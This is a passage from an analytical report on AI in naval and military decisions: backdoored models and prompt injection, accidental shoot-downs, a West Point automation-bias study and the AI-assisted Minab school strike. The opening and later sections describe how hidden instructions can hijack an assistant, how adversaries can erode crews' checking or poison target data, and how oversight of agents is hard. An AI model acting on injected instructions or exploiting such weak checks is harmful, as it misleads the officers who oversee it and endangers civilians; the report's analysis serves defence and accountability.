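These measures are still worth having. Most of the evidence on backdoors and injections comes from experiments, while ordinary break-ins happen every day, and an intruder with access to a model's weights or training data can do everything described above more easily. A navy would be wrong to neglect its passwords in order to guard against poisoned web pages. They also limit the damage when a model goes wrong. For example, an assistant that can read the track database but not edit it can't delete a contact, even if a document it reads contains hidden instructions to do so.

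However, recovery is harder than after a break-in, when staff can isolate the affected computer and restore it from a clean copy. If a model has a backdoor, every copy has it, including the backups. The fleet may have to return to an older model or do without one until somebody trains a replacement. After an injection, investigators have to find one hostile sentence among everything the assistant read. Dziemian and colleagues consider an agent's activity logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

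Hu and colleagues recommend checking a model's actions before they take effect, for example with a list of permitted commands or a person who confirms the dangerous ones. This works whatever the trigger was, because a hijacked agent still has to issue a command before it can do harm. The check is much weaker for software that only advises. A summary that wrongly describes a ship as inspected contains no forbidden command, and an officer could find the mistake only by checking the original documents.

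## Do officers catch the machine's mistakes?

An officer with full authority to reject bad advice still has to notice that it is bad. Official inquiries into three sets of accidental shoot-downs describe crews who had very little time to do so. None of these crews used a modern learned model, but like crews with newer software, they had to decide whether to believe what their equipment displayed.

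### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The flight left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with airlines. The cruiser's Aegis combat system detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, and about seven minutes later the ship shot it down.

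The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes. The radar showed the aircraft climbing the whole time. Its transponder, which answers radio queries about an aircraft's identity, sent the code the control tower had assigned, in the mode civil aircraft use. This was weak evidence of an airliner, because military aircraft can also use that mode, and Iranian ones sometimes did.

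The crew believed the contact was an Iranian F-14 fighter. A few minutes before the launch, the identification supervisor saw a military code on a separate display. The supervisor had pointed this equipment at the aircraft as it took off, but the equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically and kept collecting replies from the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day let radio signals travel unusually far. The ship's intelligence linked the code to F-14s, and the supervisor announced that the contact was an F-14.

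The air-defence coordinator asked a sailor to check the published flight schedule, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although the console in front of him should have shown it climbing. At missile launch, the airliner was at 12,950 feet and flying at 385 knots. The captain's crew later reported 7,800 feet and 445 knots. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

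Navy medical specialists attributed the false reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a story unconsciously changes the facts to fit it. The equipment may have added to the confusion. Aegis first tracked the airliner as number 4474 and later as 4131. While the airliner was still approaching, 4474 belonged to another contact 110 miles away, and one operator called up that number for five seconds. That contact was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew later gave for the airliner. The similar speeds could be a coincidence, and the inquiry did not list the change of number as a cause.

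The inquiry does not support the common claim, repeated in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had promised that Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was following, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". Aegis supplied a height, a speed and a code, and people had to work out what the aircraft was. A weaker version of the claim is true, because the inquiry concluded that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the system's data.

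*Vincennes* is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because nobody considered the machine's advice and rejected it. The crew matched a real signal to the wrong aircraft, believed the result and stopped checking it against the other data. The officer who advised the captain on air defence had the correct altitude on a console in front of him, but relied on shouted reports because he trusted the people making them.

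On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two watchstanders thought the aircraft was a regular passenger flight, and their captain judged it no threat. On *Vincennes*, one officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. *Vincennes*' captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the contact kept its F-14 label.

The Navy was investigating its own people and put much of the blame on Iran, so its opinions about fault should be treated with some caution. The tape data is better evidence, and the readings from *Sides* match it. Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

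### A bomber mistaken for a missile

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft's transponder did not respond to the battery's identification signal, probably because of a fault.

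The battery's crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and done little to prepare them for false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed. Waiting might therefore have saved the aircraft, but it could have killed the battery's crew if the missile had been real.

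This was automation bias, and it happened again ten days later, when a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot after the system had reported a missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the enemy fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a theatre with some 60 Patriot units. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen somewhere.

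### Two jets mistaken for cruise missiles

On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18F from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea, and nearly hit a second jet. The cruiser had been in the area for four days. Its crew mistook both jets for cruise missiles, according to Militarnyi's *Fighter Jets Mistaken for Missiles*. They had some reason to expect missiles, because Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023.

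The ship's equipment gave the crew unreliable information. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network ships and jets use to share data, had "noticeably degraded" and kept failing. The equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from others also had faults, which the carrier strike group had left largely unaddressed. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that watchstanders told investigators about out-of-date replies, missing displays and replies that did not match the tracks in the shared radar picture.

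Such faults make a missing reply weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose a missile never sends a friendly reply and the display misses 2% of the replies from friendly jets. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that a contact is a missile rather than a friendly jet by 50. If the display misses 30% of them, it multiplies those odds by only about 3.3. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew can judge a missing reply correctly only if it knows how often the equipment has been failing.

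In the summary of its investigation, the U.S. Navy emphasises people and their preparation, blaming a lack of training with the rest of the strike group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not press their objections hard enough. The crew had to decide with equipment that left out evidence, and nobody successfully challenged the decision, so the *Gettysburg* case doesn't fit neatly under automation bias or algorithm aversion.

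On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what US Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz confirmed* (2026). That phrase could describe a human mistake, a software error or both.

### The West Point experiment

Accidents can show how a check fails but not how often, because there is seldom an inquiry when a crew catches a machine's mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tried to measure this in an experiment comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

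Each participant did ten trials, five easier and five harder. They had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. A message then gave the opinion of a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The participant could keep the first answer or change it. The advice was right or wrong at random, and in some trials none arrived.

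Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the easier trials with AI advice, where participants could see everything they needed to find the right answer.

| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
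| Did not switch when the AI was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the trials in the second row, including those in which the AI was right. The estimated rates cover only trials with wrong advice, and adjust for differences such as age, sex and practice score. By this estimate, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4–12.1% for cadets and 15.0–21.3% for civilians, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

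The last row, the paper's measure of algorithm aversion, is poor evidence that cadets reject good advice or that training has failed to stop them from doing so. The count probably includes people who had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch. Otherwise, since the AI was right in about half the trials, 45% of all trials would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten pieces of good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that not switching can reflect confidence in a first answer as well as distrust.

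The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers after any advice. The rates are 23% for civilians and 14% for cadets in its summary statistics, but 11.6% and 6.5% in its discussion, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The higher figures exclude trials without advice, but including them would lower the figures by only about a tenth. In both sets, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as civilians.

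On the lower set of figures, cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Civilians barely distinguished between the two. Both advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding to a label. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust, and paying attention to testing is sensible in real life. But a crew that relies on such a label depends on the honesty and skill of whoever did the testing.

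### How far the result reaches

The practice scores weaken the comparison. With only two possible answers, the civilians' 52% is about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their first answer to an adviser's opinion, so some of the civilians' switching may have been reasonable. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores and still finds a gap, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

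The surveys were also three years apart. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become part of ordinary life. Attitudes to a message from an AI may have changed a good deal in that time, even though, as Kahn and colleagues argue, identifying an aircraft from its shape does not depend on knowing about technology.

The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' advantage. Cadets knew more about AI and were more doubtful that it is more accurate than people. But knowledge of AI and experience with it made no detectable difference to who followed wrong advice after controlling for who was a cadet. Selection into West Point or effort on the survey could also explain the result. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit.

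The participants were also cadets, not serving officers, and they did one task for about twelve minutes, in safety, with no gunfire or second emergency. The experiment included no enlisted operators, who made the crucial reports on *Vincennes*. It also could not test whether people miss a threat when the machine raises no alarm. The result is good evidence that some future officers can resist bad advice under mild time pressure, but weak evidence of how people would perform in a combat information centre at the end of a six-hour watch.

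### Why better software can get less scrutiny

Checking software that is nearly always right starts to feel like a waste of time. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

In a hypothetical example, software that is right 90% of the time makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. A wary crew catches 80% of them, so 20 get through. An improved version is right 99% of the time and makes 10 mistakes, but the crew has relaxed and catches 20% of them, so 8 get through. The better software is still safer, even though the crew has become much worse at checking it.

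The comparison changes when an enemy makes the software mislabel one particular boat. The false label has a 20% chance of getting past the wary crew and an 80% chance of getting past the relaxed crew. Improving the software therefore makes this attack four times as likely to succeed, unless the improvement also makes the software harder to deceive.

Time pressure makes checking harder still. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, review studies in which people with more time checked an AI's suggestions and made more accurate decisions, while people with tight deadlines tended to follow the AI. The captain of *Vincennes* had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats and less than a minute on the final decision.

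Fear of failing to act adds to the pressure. On a warship the incentives can favour action, although Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which might be expected to make officers hesitate. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate *Stark*, which had not fired at the aircraft that launched them. The *Vincennes* inquiry lists that attack among the influences on the captain a year later.

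### Attacking the crew's trust

An enemy can exploit these habits by leaving the software alone until its good record leads the crew to stop checking, then causing a single serious error. It can also cause a few obvious errors early so that the crew stops using the software.

Fan and colleagues describe evidence that people come to trust a system and relax their checks as it proves accurate, but that a few conspicuous errors can make them reluctant to use it again, because bad experiences weigh more than good ones. They then simulated attacks on a series of decisions. More frequent attacks did not always do more damage, and a few well-timed ones could have more influence. The simulated users followed rules that the researchers had written, so the results do not predict what real crews would do, but they are a reason to run the experiment with them.

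They also treat lost trust as a limit on the attacker, since software that nobody uses cannot mislead anyone. That makes sense if the attacker wants to cause wrong decisions, but an enemy with the aim Thompson described may be satisfied just to have the software switched off.

Suppose a harbour-defence system reliably detects disguised attack boats. For two weeks, an enemy sends harmless speedboats towards the anchorage at the speed that triggers an alarm. The watch responds every time and finds fishermen. The enemy hasn't touched the software, and every alarm has been correct by the system's rules. If the officer then raises the alarm threshold to let the crew sleep, the enemy has gained almost as much as it would have by hacking the system.

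A crew can protect itself by recording what caused each false alarm and comparing notes with other ships. False alarms in ordinary traffic are a nuisance, but if ten come from boats that left the same jetty, they may be part of a reconnaissance effort, and the crew should investigate the jetty before changing the settings. Officers also need a way to tell sabotage from poor maintenance, since *Gettysburg*'s equipment was unreliable without any known enemy interference.

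### Approval and control

Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports testimony to Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Witnesses argued that AI is playing a larger part in identifying and recommending targets while leaving people less time to intervene. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two smaller institutes.

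Several of these organisations campaign on the subject, and they offer an argument about what approval is worth, not new measurements. The *Vincennes* inquiry supports their warning. Before firing, the captain asked his superior, the commander of the regional task force, who told him to warn the aircraft first and otherwise agreed. But the commander had no usable live data link to the ship and could not check the report that the aircraft was an F-14. Both officers had real authority, and both approved the attack on the basis of the same mistaken identification.

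To control a decision, an officer needs information that did not come from the recommendation, enough time to use it, and a realistic chance to refuse. The captain of *Vincennes* had the chance to refuse and at first did so, holding fire when his air-defence officer wanted to engage at 20 miles. But he lacked time, and he did not use the independent information available. A headquarters that approves targets by the thousand may have a similar problem even when it is not under attack, which is one reason the use of Maven before the Minab strike matters.

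### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training is the most popular remedy. Under the US declaration on responsible military AI, states should train personnel to understand these systems and resist automation bias. The West Point result is encouraging, although it does not show that training caused the difference. The content of the training also matters, since Patriot crews had been taught to trust the software. The *Vincennes* inquiry recommended exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners among the hostile ones. Such exercises would reward crews for holding fire, which many air-defence exercises do not.

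A short course could even make officers worse at catching the machine's mistakes. An earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn used the same aircraft task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were more inclined to follow it too readily, a tendency that levelled off among people who knew the most. The study compared different people at one time rather than following anyone through a course, so it suggests this risk but doesn't prove it. A navy should still test crews after a half-day introduction before assuming it helped.

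Babick's recommendation to practise without the system is logically strong but has little direct evidence behind it. A person who can't identify an aircraft alone has almost no way to notice when the software gets it wrong. Cadets were better than civilians at the task and followed fewer wrong answers, but once the analysis accounted for the other differences, practice scores did not predict who would be misled. Practice may also have a drawback, because Fan and colleagues cite research in which more self-confident people defer less to AI even when its confidence is very high. Crews would need to practise both with and without the software to learn when they do better and when the software does.

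Changes to displays have the clearest support from the *Vincennes* case, because they address faults that investigators found. The ship's large shared screens could not show altitude in real time, so people had to read it on a smaller display or hear it from someone else. The inquiry recommended adding altitude to the large screens, and Crowe suggested a simple indicator showing whether a contact was climbing or descending. The inquiry also recommended looking for a way to make the transponder equipment follow the selected aircraft automatically, which would have prevented the misplaced military code.

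Showing uncertainty is harder to get right. A display that reads "87% hostile" helps only if about 87% of such contacts are hostile, and an attacker who causes a false label may also be able to raise the number. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that very simple explanations and mentally demanding ones can both increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. It also found that the most effective designs make users question an output and verify it independently. A display could encourage this by showing the age of the last transponder reply, or by warning that the equipment has been dropping replies all week.

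Required independent checks therefore have the best general support, although little of it comes from crews in combat. After *Vincennes*, Crowe recommended that a senior air-defence officer confirm important reports, such as a descent, especially just before the captain has to decide. About 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Reading one number from a console takes two or three seconds, so there was time for this check. It might not have saved the airliner, since the captain had other reasons to fire, but it would have shown him that the reported descent was false.

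The check has to be independent. Three other watchstanders on *Vincennes* supported the report of a descent, but investigators could not establish that they had reached this conclusion separately. People who hear the same shout on the same network may add little to the first person's opinion. A better rule would have a second person read the altitude before hearing what the first person thinks it is. The captain would also have to make clear that a junior sailor may say "climbing" when everyone else is saying "descending", the kind of backup that *Gettysburg* lacked.

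A captain can test whether any of this works for the ship's own crew. During an exercise, trainers could secretly plant 20 wrong labels among many correct ones and count how many the watch catches. If it catches 15, the measured rate is 75%, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The rate would probably be lower if the exercise were repeated near the end of a night watch, with the network failing and a second emergency under way, and that result is more important to know.

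## The Minab school strike and responsibility for AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli air campaign, the US military attacked a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. US forces used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets in the campaign. The military had about seven years to catch the mistake that led it to attack the school, whereas the crews of *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries had minutes to catch a mistake.

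### What happened at the school

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. According to Amnesty International (2026), US officials said the air strikes began at 9.45am, and the provincial governor said the school was attacked at 10.45am. A reconstruction by the news agency AP (2026) describes calls, made before the missile arrived, asking parents to collect their children.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of three independent experts, published the most detailed official account in September. It counted 157 dead, including 123 children, fifteen of whom were six years old (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Most other counts are between about 150 and 180. Khaama Press (2026), an Afghan news agency, puts the number of children killed at 268, which no other account supports.

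YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes the UN investigators' finding that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". They identified seven detonation points across the school and the naval base next to it. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart. After the first exploded on the lower floor, children went upstairs, where the second hit and killed many of them.

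Weapons specialists identified the munition as an RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk. RGM and UGM denote the versions built for surface ships and submarines, so a naval crew probably fired it. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

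The UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The United States did not answer the mission's three letters, so the mission had much stronger evidence of where the missiles landed than of why anyone had chosen the building.

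### How the school stayed on the target list

Almost everything known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. The main exception is the building's change of use, which outsiders can check. The building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. An Al Jazeera analysis of satellite images and public information, cited by the New Lines Institute, found that the school had been a separate civilian institution since 2016, with no access through military checkpoints.

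The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a June investigation by Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official database from which the US military develops its targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry in the database. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors criticised the system's long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

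CENTCOM officers then created the strike coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to preliminary findings that the New York Times reported in March and Futurism relayed. The Times also reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the school became separate, and may already have shown the new walls and entrance. A reviewer would have known these were changes only by comparing the image with an older one. Newer images might therefore not have been enough unless someone also asked what the building was now used for.

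In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials describe the usual checks. A fixed site like the one at Minab goes on a list that the military has compiled over decades and its lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at the target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab.

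Another check, called target vetting, is optional and tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM carried it out.

In a July CNN report, three unnamed sources said that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If they are right, someone went ahead knowing that the data might be out of date, which is worse than overlooking a note.

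Press accounts also report that Maven recommended the site as a target and that some staff expected the software to flag stale data. Neither point is an official finding, but both are plausible. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that commanders can use Maven to generate target lists by category, such as radar stations. A request for naval facilities near the Strait of Hormuz could return every site with that label in the database, including a mislabelled school, so the software could recommend a school while doing what its user asked. Staff who took the lack of a warning as a sign that a person or system had checked the age of the data would have shown a less obvious form of automation bias.

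This weakness is also a security risk, because an enemy who gained access to the database could relabel a hospital as a barracks, or a missile store as a school. Checks that missed an accidental error for seven years would be unlikely to catch recent tampering.

### The unpublished inquiry

On 5 March, Reuters reported that an internal investigation had found US forces probably responsible for the strike. The New York Times (2026) noted that the preliminary findings undercut President Trump's earlier suggestion that Iran could be to blame. The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM. According to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version in April and that CENTCOM then held on to it.

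Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

Some of the internal inquiry's conclusions leaked in September. Khaama Press, citing Bloomberg, reported that the inquiry blamed a series of failures, including old information that still classed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) adds that US officials knew within hours that US forces were responsible. Press TV is Iranian state media and has a motive to stress this, but it attributes the claim to officials involved in the American inquiry.

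Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. By early December there was still no sign of publication. In 1988 the Pentagon released a censored version of the *Vincennes* inquiry less than seven weeks after the ship shot down an airliner.

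The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. The DIA had reasons to be careful about starting one unasked. It had earlier reviewed the effect of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without an express request from CENTCOM. The results undermined Trump's description of the damage, and the agency's director later lost his job. Analysts who saw that might well wait for an order before looking for a mistake, though this doesn't prove that fear delayed the Minab review.

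### The dispute over the software

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Albergotti largely supports the company, arguing that human analysts made the mistake and that AI would have been unlikely to make it. An internet search could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

Albergotti's article could not clear the software, because it was written in March, when the military was still investigating whether any AI model or data-processing software was to blame. It does correct an early misunderstanding about Claude, the language model that Maven used, which drew much of the first criticism. Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, argues that this criticism had little to do with reality, because the targeting ran on Maven, which hardly anyone was discussing. Reports disagree about what Claude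 did. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents.

Critics of the campaign's pace worry more about how little chance anyone had to catch the error than about where it came from. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that commanders, who are supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently, may become too willing to accept them. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One officer approving all of them would have had at most 86 seconds for each. By 11 March the total had reached 5,500, an average of more than 450 a day.

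Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, warned of the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review", but also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

Two thought experiments help to separate these explanations. In the first, the data is the same but there is no AI. The false entry would still have been in the database, and the reviewers would still have had old images. American planners had relied on target lists of this kind long before Maven, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old. A staff working by hand could easily have chosen the same building.

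However, if the staff could have prepared only half as many targets a day, and this site was not among the most urgent, the missile might have hit the building on the second or third day instead. By then the school would probably have been closed, since calls to collect the children had already gone out on the first morning. The pace of the campaign may therefore have affected how many people died, even if it did not affect the choice of target. This would not be true if planners had always put the site in the opening wave, and nobody has published the information needed to settle the question.

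In the second thought experiment, the AI is the same but the staff have more time. The correction had already sat unused for seven years, so the extra hours would have helped only if someone had used them to vet the target, compare images or search for the address.

There was probably enough time to check the targets properly before the war. Suppose each check takes an analyst half an hour. Checking 1,000 targets then takes 500 hours, or two and a half working days for 25 analysts. The same team could check all 5,500 targets in less than three weeks. This building had stood in the same place for years, unlike targets that appear only after the fighting starts. The United States and Israel also chose the day the campaign began.

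Palantir is therefore probably right that its software did not create the false entry, but Maven may still have played a part. If the software put the site on a list of recommendations without showing the age of the data, it made an old record look like a current judgement. Similarly, in the case of the false report about the Chinese ship, AI turned a chatbot's answer into a standard intelligence report. The Pentagon has not disclosed what the staff saw on their screens, so it is unclear whether this happened at Minab.

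### Fewer people to protect civilians

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to reduce harm to civilians. The Intercept (2026) cites a report that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Two current defence officials confirmed that it was no larger in July 2026, and officials also said that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Politico, as relayed by The Daily Beast, reported that a workforce of 200 was cut by 90%. The two reports may be counting different groups, but both describe a cut of more than three-quarters.

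It is harder to show that these cuts caused the strike. The false entry predates them by years, and no public evidence shows that the missing staff would have reviewed this site. The cuts could still have removed people who might have insisted on vetting, or who would have known to ask when anyone had last checked a building beside a base. They also make it harder to learn from the strike. The Pentagon's inspector general evaluated the department's civilian-harm plan and lists the evaluation among its reports for May (DoD Inspector General, 2026).

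### Using AI to check the targets

The Pentagon has responded to the failure partly by turning to more AI. Three weeks after the strike, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a memo making Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the memo was meant to speed up AI-enabled decisions. The designation would have secured Maven's place in the military whatever the inquiry found.

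Some targeting specialists want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon moved in this direction after the June investigation by announcing an initiative for AI agents. Checking public sources would address part of the cause, because the school appeared in public listings and a simple automated search could have found it without any link to the analyst's tool.

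The benefit depends on having enough people to check the warnings. In a hypothetical list of 10,000 targets, 50 are sites listed by mistake. Software that catches 90% of these errors and wrongly flags 5% of the valid targets would produce 45 real warnings and about 498 false ones, so only one warning in twelve would be real. At half an hour each, checking all the warnings would take one analyst about 34 working days. That time is easy to find before a war but very hard to find in its first days.

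The software would also miss five of the 50 errors. If staff believed it had checked everything, they might look less carefully at those five than they do now. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data. That expectation would be better founded with this software, but relying on it could still get people killed.

Automated image analysis is a different task, and the public figures for it are poor. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, and the building in Minab, unlike a camouflaged tank, was in plain sight but wrongly labelled. Still, a navy should want current results for detecting changes in a building's use before it relies on software to notice that a barracks has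 become a clinic.

An enemy can also manipulate public sources. Iran could add a fictitious school to an online map beside a missile battery. The trick would work every time if the software automatically removed the battery from the target list, but would gain Iran only a delay if the software asked a person to check. Mistaking a real civilian building for a military one is more dangerous. A clinic in a small town may not appear on any map, so finding nothing online is weak evidence that a building is military.

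None of this replaces the basic repair, which is to make sure that an analyst's correction reaches the people who choose targets. A check against public maps might have caught the Minab error, but it would miss a change described only in a classified report. Linking the databases would catch such a change. So would a rule, which needs no AI, that no one may approve a fixed target unless somebody has verified its use within, say, the past year.

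### The commander's duty

Under the law of armed conflict, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out the rule. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

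Officers who have more time and more ways to check a target must therefore do more to meet the same duty. The captain of a destroyer with an aircraft eight minutes away may have only a radar track, a transponder code and a few radio calls. A headquarters choosing a building to strike on the first day of a war can order new images, ask the DIA and search the internet. Amnesty International concluded in March that the United States had broken the law by failing to take all feasible precautions, according to Common Dreams.

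Several American politicians called the strike a mistake. An article in Lawfare, a site on national security law, explains that attacking a school by mistake is different from attacking one deliberately, but failing to take the necessary precautions can itself break the law. One such precaution is to keep an up-to-date no-strike list, a register of protected places such as schools and hospitals.

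Individual criminal guilt is a separate question, and courts generally judge commanders by what they knew or could reasonably have learned at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic on the charge of devastating northern Norway without military need. The tribunal accepted that he had honestly, though wrongly, believed the Soviet army would pursue him.

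A commander who had never heard of the 2019 note could use a similar defence for Minab. The note was in a tool that did not feed the target database, so reading the target's database entry would not have revealed it. The defence would be much weaker for an officer who had received one of the warnings CNN's sources describe. It would also be weaker for an officer who skipped vetting to save time, because a routine check might have corrected that officer's ignorance.

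Command responsibility in the strict legal sense makes a commander answerable for subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It fits this case badly because dozens of people may each have made a small error over ten years without any of them committing a crime. The United States can still be responsible as a state even if no officer is guilty. International law treats its armed forces as one body, so the government cannot excuse itself by pointing out that one office failed to tell another.

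In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined the legality of the strike in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, but they had to rely on the evidence available. That evidence does not show who knew that the data was old, when they knew it or what they did next, and personal responsibility depends on those facts.

### What an officer can be expected to know

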